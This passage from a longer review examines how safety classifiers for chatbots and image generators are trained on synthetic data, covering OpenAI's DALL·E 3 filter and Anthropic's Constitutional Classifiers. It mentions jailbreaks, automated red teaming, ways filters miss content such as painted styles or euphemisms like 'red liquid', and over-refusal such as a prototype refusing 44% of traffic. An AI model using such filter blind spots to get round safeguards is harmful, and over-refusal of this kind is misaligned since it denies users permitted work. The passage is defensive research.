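The team considers the first-stage classifier the best here, with a false-positive rate of 0.70% and an accuracy of 99.24%. That accuracy is lower than the 99.84% a program would get by flagging nothing. Eight positive items are too few to measure recall, but few false alarms and several misses are what one would expect from a classifier that had learned to treat machine-written text as safe.

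The comparison between human and synthetic text gives the most direct evidence about the distribution shift. Training on synthetic text cut false alarms by more than a third, with no visible loss of recall. But about 23% of the human-written training texts were advice, compared with 15% of the synthetic ones, and a classifier trained on a smaller share of positives tends to flag less. The classifier trained on synthetic text also raised fewer false alarms on HeAL, but it caught less advice there.

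### Real and generated pictures

Image classifiers face a similar shift, from photographs to generated pictures. For *UnsafeBench* (2024), Qu, Shen and colleagues labelled 5,060 images from the web and 5,086 from Lexica, a gallery of AI-generated pictures. They tested eight classifiers, some of them general models prompted to do the task. The table shows F1 on sexual images for five of the eight.

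| Classifier | Trained for the task on | Real images | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW_Detector | Real images | 0.783 | 0.678 |
| NudeNet | Real images | 0.650 | 0.596 |
| MultiHeaded | Generated images | 0.692 | 0.815 |
| LLaVA | No task training | 0.674 | 0.866 |
| GPT-4V | No task training | 0.866 | 0.827 |

The two classifiers trained on real images did worse on generated images than on real ones, while the one trained on generated images did better. But LLaVA improved even more without that training, so the generated images may have been easier for some models. The effect varies by category. Q16, another classifier trained on real images, fell from 0.693 to 0.612 on violence but rose from 0.630 to 0.836 on shocking content.

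Qu and colleagues noticed that the classifiers often misjudged generated pictures that looked like paintings or combined several images in a grid. To test this, they took real images that the classifiers had judged correctly and gave them an oil-painting style or a grid layout. After they removed variations whose content had changed, 17 originals remained. Because the classifiers had judged all the originals correctly, accuracy could only fall, but it generally fell further as the style grew stronger and the grids larger, which suggests that style and layout themselves affect the classifiers' judgements.

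Newer measurements cover only generated images, so they can't show how much of the error comes from the shift. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compared three classifiers with human labels on 400 generated images. Stable Diffusion's built-in filter agreed with people on 59.0% of them, the Unsafe Diffusion classifier on 73.5% and OpenAI's Moderation endpoint on 89.2%. The Unsafe Diffusion classifier, which Qu and colleagues call MultiHeaded, was trained on a different collection of generated images, and that did not make it reliable on this one. In *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos had people judge 1,500 images from five open models and found that moderation tools had high precision but low recall.

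Labelling generated images with a classifier is also risky. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) ran four safety classifiers on the output of one image generator. The share judged unsafe ranged from 9.2% to 19.3% depending on the classifier, partly because of differences in policy.

### The screened model as its own generator

If text from any model is closer to the target than human text, text from the screened model should be closer still. Call the screened model M. The probability that a particular answer *y* appears in production traffic is

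P(*y*) = Σ P(*x*) · M(*y* | *x*)

where the sum runs over all prompts *x*, P(*x*) is how often users send each prompt, and M(*y* | *x*) is the probability that M gives answer *y* to it. A developer who generates the training answers with M, under the same settings as in use, matches M(*y* | *x*) exactly and only has to find realistic prompts. Another generator would add differences in length, tone, formatting and typical mistakes. The developer can also do this before launch, when there is no traffic to collect.

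Backprompting doesn't make the prompts resemble real users' questions. Few users ask a chatbot about the advantages of reporting fatty acids in plasma as absolute concentrations, a question from the published examples. Llama's answers also stopped at 250 tokens (words or parts of words), while real answers can run much longer. Lopez-Martinez and Bafna (2025), in *Detecting sensitive medical responses in general purpose large language models*, instead generated synthetic user prompts and gave them to a commercial model. This removes the dependence on research sentences, but the prompts still have to resemble what users ask.

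Health advice is also unusually easy to generate, because Llama readily produces it. *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the hate speech study with newer models. It sent 1,836 requests to each of GPT-4, GPT-5-nano and gpt-oss, two thirds of them wrapped in jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around safety training). None of the three models produced any hate speech. A developer who needs such examples from the screened model has to find a jailbreak that works or use a version without refusal training. Text produced either way may differ from the deployed model's writing, which could make the training examples of violations a weaker match for the model's real ones. Related models may also share errors.

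The argument for a matched generator has not been tested directly. A direct test would involve training one classifier on text from the screened model and another on text from a different model, with the same prompts and labelling, then comparing them on the screened model's answers. Cheng and colleagues used only Llama as the generator and do not name the model behind their production data.

### When the screened model changes

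Companies replace their models often, and a classifier matched to the old one may not suit the new one. *HateBench* suggests the effect can be large. Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier, wrongly flagged 18.5% of GPT-3.5's harmless texts and 53.7% of GPT-4's. Shen and colleagues attribute the difference partly to swearing, which appeared in 17% of GPT-3.5's harmless texts and 53% of GPT-4's. Many of the texts came from jailbroken models, so ordinary traffic would probably change less. In the 2026 replication, OpenAI's newer moderation model also scored far lower on GPT-4's text than on GPT-3.5's (0.658 versus 0.941).

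These detectors were not matched to GPT-3.5 in the way backprompting proposes. A matched classifier could lose more, because it has closely learned the patterns in one model's output, or less, if what it learned applies to machine-written text in general. Results from another classifier may not help predict which. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) measured how often a classifier's verdict on an answer changed when retrieved documents were added to its input. Answers by Gemma 7B produced the fewest changes in two versions of Llama Guard but the most in gpt-oss-20b.

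Changing the model can also make a classifier's threshold unreliable, even when the classifier still ranks prompts about as well as before. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the language model. In the worst case, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, although AUC changed by at most 0.0058 in the main comparisons. Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts required no new labels and returned the rate to its target in all nine cases in the study's first phase.

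A text classifier does not depend on activations, so it may drift less. Its developer could still run a stored set of harmless prompts through the new model, check that the answers are harmless and use them to reset the threshold. This would restore the false-positive rate but would not teach the classifier to recognise violations in a form it has not seen. To teach it that, the developer could run the old backprompted questions through the new model and label the new groups of answers. This would take little human work, at 60 judgements a round, but Cheng and colleagues did not test it.

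## DALL·E 3's image filter: labels taken from prompts, then cleaned

OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes a classifier that checked every picture from the image generator DALL·E 3 for what OpenAI calls racy content, meaning nudity or sexual content. OpenAI probably trained the classifier on pictures from its own generator. Such pictures are easy to produce in quantity, but OpenAI had trouble labelling them correctly. The company has since moved to newer generators and a different kind of filter, but the case is still useful because OpenAI published test results for each change to the training data.

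The classifier combined CLIP, an existing model that represents a picture as a list of numbers, with a small additional model that turned those numbers into a safety score. OpenAI trained only the small model. Retraining it therefore takes little compute, but it can use only the information about a picture that is in CLIP's numbers.

To build the filters for DALL·E 2's training data, OpenAI gathered a few hundred positive and negative examples per category, then used active learning to find more. For DALL·E 3's image filter, it first tried to avoid labelling images at all.

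### Safe pictures from unsafe prompts

OpenAI ran users' prompts through a text moderation classifier and labelled each picture as racy or not according to whether the classifier flagged its prompt. OpenAI refers to "sampled images" and to flagged prompts that "generate safe images", which suggests that the pictures came from one of its own generators, but it does not name the model.

A label taken from a prompt can be wrong because the text classifier misclassified the prompt or because the image doesn't match the prompt. OpenAI noticed this mismatch in safe images whose prompts had been flagged. It had tried to remove the most explicit images from DALL·E 3's training data, and a generator trained on few explicit images will often produce a tame image from an explicit prompt.

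Labelling pictures by their prompts would probably also mark some unsafe pictures as safe. An early version of DALL·E 3 sometimes drew suggestive pictures in response to innocent prompts, such as one about a picnic in a park, and OpenAI found this especially noticeable in pictures of women. Some users also described forbidden content in innocent words, such as "red liquid" for blood.

These errors depend on what the picture shows. OpenAI may have used its 2022 text classifier, which could give higher sexual scores to texts containing "her". If so, harmless pictures of women would have been more likely than harmless pictures of men to be labelled racy, and suggestive pictures of women generated from innocent prompts would have been labelled safe. Like the mislabelled crime stories in the first section, such errors can change how the image classifier ranks pictures.

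### Relabelling with Microsoft's classifier

Checking every picture by hand would have taken too long, so OpenAI used an image classifier that Microsoft sold as an online service. The classifier examines the picture itself and returns a yes-or-no decision and a confidence score. OpenAI found the decision unreliable for its purposes, but found the score useful if it set its own threshold.

To find that threshold, the team ranked the pictures by Microsoft's score, separately for those labelled racy and those labelled safe. They drew 1,024 pictures evenly and checked them by hand to see above what score pictures were usually racy. They then used that threshold to relabel the whole set. The set's size is not public, but OpenAI later used 200,000 pictures that appear to come from the cleaned data. If so, the team relabelled about 200 pictures or more for each one they checked by hand.

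Microsoft's classifier had no access to the prompt, so it could not simply repeat the text classifier's mistakes, but it may have made others. If it gave low scores to nudity in a painted style, for example, those pictures would have become "safe" training examples. OpenAI did not publish a comparison of its finished classifier and Microsoft's on the same pictures, so it is unclear how much OpenAI's classifier improved on Microsoft's.

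### Pasting unsafe regions into safe pictures

Some pictures were harmless except for one small area, and the classifier tended to miss them. OpenAI made training examples for this case by editing pictures it already had:

1. The team selected 100,000 safe pictures and 100,000 racy ones.
2. In each safe picture they cut out a region at random, covering 20% of the area, and filled it with a racy picture. The result counted as racy.
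3. They made a second copy of the same safe picture and filled the same region with another safe picture. This copy counted as safe.

Without the safe copies, every picture with a pasted rectangle would have been racy, and the classifier could have learned to detect the rectangle's sharp edges, which don't indicate nudity in ordinary pictures. The copies make the edges and every background appear equally often under both labels. Only the content of the pasted region differs, much as only the subject differs in OpenAI's "[subject] is selfish" templates.

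Pasting also increases one kind of labelling error. If 2% of the pictures labelled safe were actually racy, about 4% of the safe copies would contain something racy, because each copy combines two pictures. OpenAI expected some labelling errors to remain after the relabelling, so it used only racy pictures with high classifier scores and safe pictures with low ones.

Separately, OpenAI changed the finished classifier to score three squares from each image, one at each end and one in the centre, and keep the highest score. It had previously scored only the central square, which covers half of an image that is twice as wide as it is high.

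### What each repair added

The table combines results from the system card. Each row includes the changes in the rows above it. The early users tried DALL·E 3 before its release. The false-positive rates come from a different test set, "eval1", which OpenAI does not describe. The last column, calculated from the published percentages, shows how many of 64 difficult pictures the filter caught. Many of these pictures have small offensive regions.

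| Classifier | AUC, early users | Recall, early users | False-positive rate, eval1 | Hard pictures caught (of 64) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels from prompts | .637 | 73.5% | 22.3% | 1 |
| Tuned training settings | .739 | 83.0% | 16.9% | 7 |
| Relabelled data | .811 | 89.8% | 9.6% | 24 |
| More cleaned data | .826 | 92.5% | 10.6% | 31 |
| Pasted regions | .851 | 92.5% | 10.4% | 41 |
| Three crops | – | 93.9% | 10.4% | 50 |

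Relabelling gives the clearest result. Recall on early users' pictures rose by 6.8 points, while the false-positive rate on eval1 fell from 16.9% to 9.6%. A changed threshold cannot explain this, because it would have moved both rates in the same direction. Recall on eval1 hardly changed (87.6% to 87.4%), and AUC improved on both sets. As far as the card shows, only the pictures' labels changed. OpenAI never tested its 2022 bulk set this way, so this is better evidence that wrong labels were hurting performance.

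Tuning the training settings, before anyone had corrected a label, produced nearly half of the total rise in AUC on early users' pictures. A developer who compared only the first and last classifiers would overestimate how much the data contributed.

The recall percentages are consistent with a set of 147 racy pictures from early users. If the set was that size, the classifier caught ten more of them after relabelling, four more with the additional cleaned data and two more with the three crops. Pasting did not help it catch any more, but AUC rose by .025, so the classifier ranked these pictures better.

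The later steps are harder to interpret. The additional cleaned data may have differed from the earlier data in content as well as quantity. The false-positive rate also rose by a point when this data was added, so part of the gain in recall may have come from the classifier flagging more images of every kind. Pasting added up to 200,000 training pictures. OpenAI did not test the same number of unedited pictures, so some of the ten extra detections may have come from having more data. Pasting is still the more likely cause, because the gain was largest on the set with small offensive regions and the false-positive rate did not rise in this step.

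That set has only 64 pictures, so the 95% interval for 31 detections runs from about 37% to 60%, and for 41 detections from about 52% to 75%. The first classifier caught only one picture, which suggests that OpenAI had collected the set from that classifier's misses. Almost any change to a classifier will catch some of the pictures its predecessor missed, so the early gains in the column look larger than they would on a new set. All 64 pictures are racy, so the set does not measure false alarms, and a program that flagged everything would get a perfect score.

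Using three crops helped the final classifier much more than the first classifier, whose detections rose from one to two. Looking at the edges of a picture does little good if the classifier can't recognise what is there. The number of false alarms the extra crops add is unknown. Taking the highest of three scores can only increase the number of flags, yet recall and the false-positive rate on eval1 changed by less than a tenth of a point. The most likely reason is that the eval1 pictures are square, which makes the three crops identical. If so, testing on eval1 could not have revealed extra false alarms on wide or tall pictures.

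### False alarms on early users' pictures

OpenAI gives no false-positive rate for the early users' pictures, but AUC, the chance that a racy picture outscores a harmless one, sets a minimum. The racy picture always scores higher when it is above the threshold and the harmless one is below it. With recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*,

AUC ≥ *r*(1 − *f*)

For the classifier trained on pasted regions, 0.851 ≥ 0.925 × (1 − *f*), so *f* is at least 8%. That minimum assumes the classifier always ranks a racy picture below a harmless one when both fall on the same side of the threshold. If it ranks such pairs no better than chance, *f* is about 22%, and if it ranks them better than chance, *f* is higher.

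A product that blocked a fifth of harmless pictures would be very annoying to use, so either the harmless pictures in this test were unusually hard to classify, or OpenAI used a higher threshold in the released product, which would also have reduced recall. OpenAI wrote that it was still experimenting with thresholds.

Results also differed greatly between test sets. The classifier trained on prompt labels already had an AUC of .984 on a set that OpenAI labels "redteam", presumably pictures from deliberate attempts to break the rules, but only .637 on early users' pictures. A team that tested only on the redteam set would have seen almost no need to clean the data.

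### Two feedback loops

OpenAI chose the pictures to paste using the scores of "a trained racy classifier", most likely an earlier version of the one being trained. It collected examples on which the classifier and the label agreed, unlike the error-seeking methods described earlier, which collected disagreements. Wrong labels should therefore have been rare, but the examples could teach the classifier little about content it did not already recognise. They mainly added examples of that content in a small part of a picture.

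This kind of selection doesn't correct the earlier version's blind spots. If the earlier version gave low scores to a style of nude, that style would not appear among the pasted racy regions. If Microsoft's service also missed that style, it could appear among the safe backgrounds.

The other loop ran from the classifier back to the generator. When the filter flagged a picture, the system sent the prompt to DALL·E 3 again with a special marker, and the generator then used the racy classifier to avoid drawing another such picture. OpenAI based this on classifier guidance, a method that Dhariwal and Nichol published in 2021 for diffusion models, which start from random noise and turn it into a picture over many small steps. In its usual form, the method adds a second term to the direction of each step:

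direction = ∇ log *p*(*x*) + *s* · ∇ log C(safe | *x*)

Here *x* is the unfinished picture, and ∇ stands for the change to *x* that raises a quantity fastest. The term with *p*(*x*) moves the picture towards those the generator is likely to produce for the prompt. C(safe | *x*) is the classifier's probability that the picture is safe, and *s* sets how strongly the classifier influences generation. OpenAI calls its version bespoke and does not publish the formula.

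Guidance lets a user with an innocent prompt receive a picture instead of a refusal. The new picture may pass the classifier because it is less racy, or because it is racy in a way the classifier doesn't detect. Checking it again with the same classifier is weak protection against the second case, because the generator adjusted the picture to pass that check.

OpenAI reports that racy or borderline results fell to 0.7% for the release version on prompts chosen to provoke them. It does not give the earlier rate or separate the effect of guidance from that of its other measures. Its evaluations generally used output classifiers to judge the pictures. If OpenAI used the racy-image classifier here, the 0.7% would not include pictures that classifier missed, and people or an unrelated classifier would have to check for those.

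### OpenAI's later image and video filters

The *Sora System Card* (2024) reports that OpenAI reused its "existing DALL·E image classifier" for Sora, its first video generator, to check two frames per second of video for child-safety violations. The card does not specify whether this was the racy classifier.

In 2025 the main filter became a reasoning model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes a monitor that checks finished images and is "custom-trained to reason about content policies". The new image generator was part of GPT-4o and did not use diffusion, so the 2023 form of classifier guidance would not have carried over directly. OpenAI tested the system on thousands of model-written conversations, on conversations by human testers, and on prompts reflecting real use. With the prompt and image filters active, unsafe output got through least often in the synthetic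 tests (3.1%), compared with 4.5% in the human tests and 7.1% in the realistic ones.

For the *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), OpenAI tested the filters for its next video generator on harder material, videos made from testers' prompts by a helpful-only version of the model that had not been trained to refuse. For nudity and sexual content that did not involve a real person's likeness, the filters blocked 96.0% of the violating videos and 3.8% of the harmless ones. OpenAI does not mention using the helpful-only model for training. It withdrew the Sora product in April 2026.

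A month after the Sora 2 card, OpenAI identified Safety Reasoner as the model that checks both images and Sora 2 videos as they are generated. OpenAI trained it on experts' judgements, which are a much better source of labels than a text classifier's classification of the prompt. The company has not said where the training images came from or how many were AI-generated.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) shows how badly labels taken from prompts would work with a newer generator. OpenAI used prompts designed to produce violating images in all its policy categories, then judged each result by the consensus of ten runs of a grading model.

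| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Judged violating | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Violating pictures whose prompt the filter flagged | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Violating pictures that the image filter flagged | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |

Labels taken from prompts become less reliable as the generator becomes safer. Labelling these pictures by the purpose of their prompts would be wrong for 78% of them in standard mode and 93% in thinking mode, in which the model reasons before it draws and has learned to turn unsafe requests into safe pictures. Labelling them by a prompt filter's output, as OpenAI did in 2023, would still mark 23% of the violating pictures as safe in standard mode and 52% in thinking mode.

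The image filter also had lower recall in thinking mode, probably because the model had already avoided the obvious violations, leaving subtler ones for the filter. The filter's true recall may be lower in both modes, because violating pictures that the grader also missed are not counted.

Labels taken from prompts would also be wrong much more often in some categories than in others. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) reports that 10.4% of the prompts designed to produce sexual pictures led to a safe picture, compared with 87.7% of the prompts designed to produce hateful ones. These are minimum error rates for such labels, because some of the blocked requests might also have produced safe pictures. Users would have seen a violating picture for 0.52% of the sexual prompts, down from 2.07% with Images 2.0. These percentages fit a set of 193 prompts, so the drop is from four pictures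 to one, and OpenAI does not find it statistically significant. The company's only description of the filter's training is "new training to address the feedback we've collected".

Neither of these 2026 cards gives a false-positive rate for harmless requests. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), which presents the next version, puts usage at 4 billion pictures a week. At that volume, each percentage point of false positives would block about 40 million harmless pictures a week.

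OpenAI has started to publish more about another of its image classifiers, which detects images of child sexual abuse. The classifier's model card, released in November 2026, covers the composition of the dataset, training, performance across demographic groups and precision in use (OpenAI, 2026). Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, call its publication a rare move in a field where platforms have relied on a handful of opaque classifiers.

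## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers: training data written by the company's own model

Labels taken from prompts did not work for OpenAI because its image generators often drew something tamer than the prompt had asked for. Anthropic generated text with a helpful-only model, which has not learned to refuse and so seldom writes something tamer than requested. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how such a model wrote training data for the classifiers that screen Claude, Anthropic's chatbot.

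The classifiers detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get past a model's safeguards on nearly every question in a field. One classifier checks the prompt. Another scores the answer as Claude writes it and cuts it off if the score crosses a threshold.

For the prototype, Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3.5 Sonnet into both classifiers and used them to guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet itself. Sharma and colleagues do not name the model that generated the training data, but it was probably a Claude model too, since they used a helpful-only version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write reference answers for their tests.

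### Rules for both labels

The "constitution" is a list of categories in plain English, some harmful and some harmless. The published example covers chemical weapons. Its harmful rules concern obtaining, making and using restricted chemicals, and evading the controls on them. Its harmless rules are far longer and cover three kinds of request:

- ordinary chemistry, such as household cleaners, cooking and school laboratory work
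- harmful requests outside chemistry, such as counterfeiting money
- harmless requests outside chemistry, such as planning a workout

Counterfeiting is on the harmless list because this classifier is meant to detect only one kind of harm. Without training examples of such requests labeled harmless, it could learn to flag anything criminal.

Some harmless entries reuse words from the harmful rules in another sense, such as "purification of natural gas" and "increasing concentration when working". Astroware's hard negatives similarly keep the suspicious word and change the purpose. Anthropic's rules already contain this contrast, so the generator can write as many examples of it as the developer wants.

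### From a rule to a labelled example

Anthropic turns the rules into training data in four steps:

1. A helpful-only model writes queries for the categories in the constitution.
2. The same model writes harmful and harmless answers to each query.
3. A prompted language model finds refusals among the queries and answers, and the team removes them.
4. The team translates and paraphrases the remaining examples, varies the instructions that precede them and adds disguises of the sort attackers use. Each altered copy keeps its label.

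Even helpful-only models sometimes refuse or drift off topic. Sharma and colleagues warn that both kinds of text can make the classifier worse, though they offer this as practical advice and give no measurement. A refusal to explain how to make a weapon, for example, is harmless. If it stayed in the training set with the label "harmful", the answer classifier could learn to associate apologies and safety warnings with weapons, and ordinary medical or chemical advice contains such warnings too.

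The Constitutional Classifiers paper describes no other check on the labels of these examples, though it omits some details for security reasons. The labels therefore seem to come from the prompts used to generate the examples, as in the bulk set that harmed OpenAI's 2022 classifier.

Altering the examples can add errors, because a paraphrase may lose the detail that made a question harmful. For their test set, the team had a model answer both the original and the altered question, and dropped the altered one if the two answers had too little in common. They do not mention doing the same for the training set.

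### Contractor data and real conversations

The training set also includes a pool of harmless prompts and answers that the generator did not write for this purpose. Anthropic obtained them from outside contractors, not from production traffic. The prototype's pool consisted of preference datasets, in which people compare a model's answers.

Conversations by real users come in when the team sets the thresholds. For this they used WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and OR-Bench, a test of needless refusals. They tried many pairs of thresholds for the two classifiers and chose the pair that caught the most attack attempts within three limits:

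| Harmless data | Highest false-positive rate allowed |
|---|---|
| WildChat, several turns | 0.5 points above the unguarded model |
| WildChat, single turn | 5% |
| OR-Bench | 5 points above the unguarded model |

WildChat thus affects how readily the classifiers flag a text, but not how they rank texts. The ranking comes from the synthetic examples and the contractors' data.

### One label for a whole answer

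The answer classifier has to classify an answer while the model is still generating it, but each training example has a single label for the complete text. If a harmful answer opens with two harmless paragraphs, the training target for those paragraphs is still "harmful". The training targets are therefore noisy even if every label is correct for the text as a whole.

Anthropic trains this classifier to predict the final label at every token:

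loss = λ · L(text) + Σ L(*y*, *p*ₜ)

Here *y* is the label of the whole answer, *p*ₜ is the predicted probability of harm after *t* tokens, and L(*y*, *p*ₜ) is the penalty for a wrong prediction at that point. L(text) is the ordinary next-token prediction loss, which keeps the model's skill close to its original level, and λ is the weight on this loss.

Early in training, *p*ₜ is the score at token *t* alone. The team gradually replaces it with the highest score up to that token, because a single high score ends the answer when the classifier is in use. Starting with the highest score would have made training unstable, since only one token in each text would then affect the model.

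A classifier that flags a harmful answer only at its end would do well on complete texts but still let the harmful part through. To test for this, the team took 10,000 answers to attack attempts and cut off each flagged answer where its score first crossed the threshold. Only 117 of the shortened answers, or 1.17% of all the attempts, still contained harmful information, according to a grading model.

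### How harmless examples raise recall

Sharma and colleagues tested the harmless rules by retraining without the synthetic examples based on them, while keeping the contractors' pool. Including those examples improved robustness to attacks by over 40%.

Training on harmless examples can help a classifier catch harmful requests by allowing a lower threshold for flagging. Suppose the classifier may flag at most 50 of 10,000 harmless conversations, and 100 of them contain chemistry homework that it scores at 0.9. The threshold then has to be above 0.9, so harmful requests that score 0.7 or 0.8 get through. Once the classifier has learned to score the homework at 0.2, the threshold can drop to 0.6, and the classifier catches those requests even though their scores have not changed.

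Another possible explanation is that the classifier learned to recognise the generator's style. Without the synthetic harmless examples, the generator would have written all the harmful training queries and none of the harmless ones. The steering experiments and *Fence* had the same weakness. But content seems to matter too. When the team removed the three kinds of harmless rule one at a time, synthetic text always remained under both labels, yet performance still fell each time, especially for the answer classifier. No kind was clearly the most important for both classifiers.

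### More data and more alterations

Classifiers trained on larger portions of the data had higher recall at a fixed false-positive rate. Recall also generally rose with the number of ways the team altered the examples. They ran this second test with a quarter of the training data, so the gain seems to come from variety rather than volume.

OpenAI saw the opposite when it added GPT-3's texts in bulk. But Anthropic had no large set of labelled real examples about weapons for synthetic text to dilute, and its generator was far more capable than GPT-3.

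Another experiment gives indirect evidence about the labels. The team prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet to act as a classifier and collected training examples where its classification differed from the label. If the training set contained many wrong labels, they would be concentrated among these examples, as in the searches for classifier errors described earlier. Results generally improved as the team added more of these examples, with their labels, to the prompt, which suggests that most of the labels were right. The best prompted classifier still did not match the smaller fine-tuned one.

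### "Benign" examples too close to the rules

Anthropic also used automated red teaming, in which a helpful-only model wrote attempts to get past the safeguards. To balance these attacks, a model wrote a similar number of harmless conversations about the same dangerous topics, for example about whether international law bans chemical weapons. Together, the attacks and harmless conversations made up less than 2% of the training examples in systems that used them.

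Many successful attacks drew an answer that had little to do with the original question, and training on these lowered performance. Training on every attack that passed a first check also made the classifiers refuse too much, as one would expect if many texts labelled harmful were harmless. The team therefore kept an attack only if its answer overlapped enough with a helpful-only model's answer to the original question without the attack.

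With that filter, the data improved the prototype. For the later chemical-weapons classifiers, the team left out all data from automated red teaming because preliminary experiments showed that the "benign" examples were too similar to the harmful categories and made the training data noisier. A hard negative is useful only if its label is clear. A question about treaties is clearly benign, but a longer conversation may move from the law on a substance to its properties, and a generator instructed to stay harmless will sometimes include harmful details.

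### The base model as a starting point

Sharma and colleagues trained three versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku on identical data. The base version, which had learned only to predict text, made the best classifier for both prompts and answers. A version trained to be helpful, honest and harmless and one with additional helpful-only training both did worse.

Anthropic's researchers suspect that later training gives a model a built-in standard of harm. Such a model might classify all discussion of explosives as harmful, even if the constitution covers only chemical weapons. Llama Guard's poor results on Bluesky's rules are consistent with this explanation. The generator had also been through later training, so some of its biases could still affect the classifier through the text it generated.

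### From 44% of traffic to 0.38%

Sharma and colleagues report refusals on traffic from Claude.ai, the company's chat service, for three versions:

| | Prototype | Improved version | Chemical-weapons version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built from | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Weapons covered | All four kinds | All four kinds | Chemical only |
| Automated red-teaming data | Yes | Yes | No |
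| Refusals on real traffic | about 44% | about 1.74% | 0.38 points above the unguarded model |

Anthropic tuned the prototype for robustness and invited 405 people to attack it, of whom about 183 actively participated. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours, and none of their reports contained answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. Anthropic later wrote that its bug bounty program had found one universal jailbreak. But the prototype refused 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable. If one exchange in 10,000 were harmful, fewer than one refusal in 4,000 would be justified.

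The drop to 1.74% can't be attributed to the data alone. Anthropic expanded the harmless rules, generated more examples and altered them in more ways, but it also changed the training settings, the thresholds and the underlying model. The further drop to 0.38 points came with a narrower task, since a classifier meant to detect only chemical weapons content shouldn't flag a question about viruses.

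The 0.38-point increase was measured on 5,000 random conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals. With so few, the true increase could plausibly be between 0.2 and 0.6 points.

The chemical-weapons version blocked 95% of the 5,681 held-out attack attempts, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. The attempts used disguises absent from the training data, but they all targeted the same ten questions. The test therefore measures how well the classifiers detect attacks in new disguises, and gives little information about harmful questions that the generator did not write.

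### Harmless chemistry

An average over all traffic doesn't show the error rate on the subjects closest to what the rules prohibit. The table gives false-positive rates for the chemical-weapons version on three sets of chemistry questions.

| Questions | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Easier chemistry questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test | 1.50% |
| Chemistry conversations from WildChat | 3.4% |
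| Graduate-level chemistry questions from GPQA, a science test | 26.05% |

The WildChat figure counts only what the classifiers blocked beyond the 3.6% that Claude itself refused. It is about nine times the increase on general traffic, and may be slightly too low because the team used WildChat to set the thresholds.

Sharma and colleagues attribute the 26% to the classifier's limited understanding of difficult chemistry. As evidence, they report that larger classifiers generally flagged fewer of these questions at equal robustness. The training data may also be partly responsible. The published harmless rules for chemistry mostly cover everyday products, school lessons and well-known industrial processes. A generator working from them would write few questions that resemble a graduate exam, so the classifier would see advanced chemistry mainly in harmful examples. A larger model can fill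 some of that gap with its own knowledge, so the effect of size fits both explanations. Adding harmless rules for graduate chemistry and retraining a classifier of the same size would distinguish between the two explanations.

### Turning false alarms into new rules

In preliminary experiments, the team looked for subjects that the current classifier flagged too often, added them to the constitution's harmless rules, had the generator write examples for them, and retrained the classifier. They report that this reduced false positives but give no figures.

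This loop also searches for the classifier's errors, but it avoids the main problem with the searches by Apple and others, which collect wrong labels because they select individual texts where the classifier's output differs from the label. Anthropic's loop instead selects a subject, and the generator writes new examples on it whether or not the classifier gets them right. Wrong labels should therefore be no more common in these examples than in the rest of the synthetic data.

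If a new harmless rule is too broad, the generator may write text that the harmful rules cover and label it harmless. Collecting false alarms also won't reveal the harmful requests that the classifier misses, so Anthropic has to look for those separately through red teaming.

### The 2026 successor

Anthropic changed the architecture much more than the data for the system's successor, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The new system combines the exchange classifier, which reads prompt and answer together, with a first stage that screens all traffic and takes little compute. This first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the activations Claude already produces while answering. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the final score is a weighted average of the two stages' scores.

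The synthetic data comes from the same pipeline as in 2025, with rules for all four kinds of weapon. The exchange classifier did not need its own training method, because the team found that the ordinary prompt classifier worked well on whole exchanges.

To train the probe, Anthropic replaced the pipeline's yes-or-no labels with scores that a classifier built from Claude Sonnet 4 gave each exchange. The two kinds of label worked about equally well. This is weak evidence that the original labels were accurate, because the scoring classifier had presumably learned from the same kind of labels and could have repeated their errors. The probe needed only about a quarter of the data, and adding more did not improve it.

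The team also found a better way to handle answers that start harmlessly. If two answers share an opening and only one turns harmful, equal penalties at every token push the score for the opening towards 0.5. The probe's training therefore gives each token a weight:

*w*ₜ = exp(*z*ₜ) / Σ exp(*z*ₛ)

Here *z*ₜ is the probe's raw score, averaged over the last 16 tokens, and the sum runs over all the tokens in the exchange. A low score gets almost no weight, so the probe can give the harmless opening of a harmful answer a low score without a large penalty. A high score in a harmless answer gets a high weight and a large penalty. The weighting and the averaging each reduced successful attacks, and using them together worked best.

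The external classifiers' scores on attack attempts agreed more with each other than with the probe's, even though all of them learned from the same distribution of examples. Averaging the probe's score with an external classifier's helped more than averaging the scores of two external classifiers. Classifiers trained on similar data can therefore make different mistakes, at least when they receive different kinds of input.

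### Why 0.05% does not measure the effect of data

The new system flagged 0.05% of production traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5 between December 1, 2025 and January 1, 2026. It ran in shadow mode, scoring real traffic without affecting users. Anthropic presents this as an 87% drop from the first generation's 0.38%.

For a fairer comparison in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the team rebuilt the older design, which used separate classifiers for prompts and answers. A high-risk vulnerability in the table is an attack that obtained answers to more than five of eight test questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer.

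| System | Production traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries |
|---|---|---|---|
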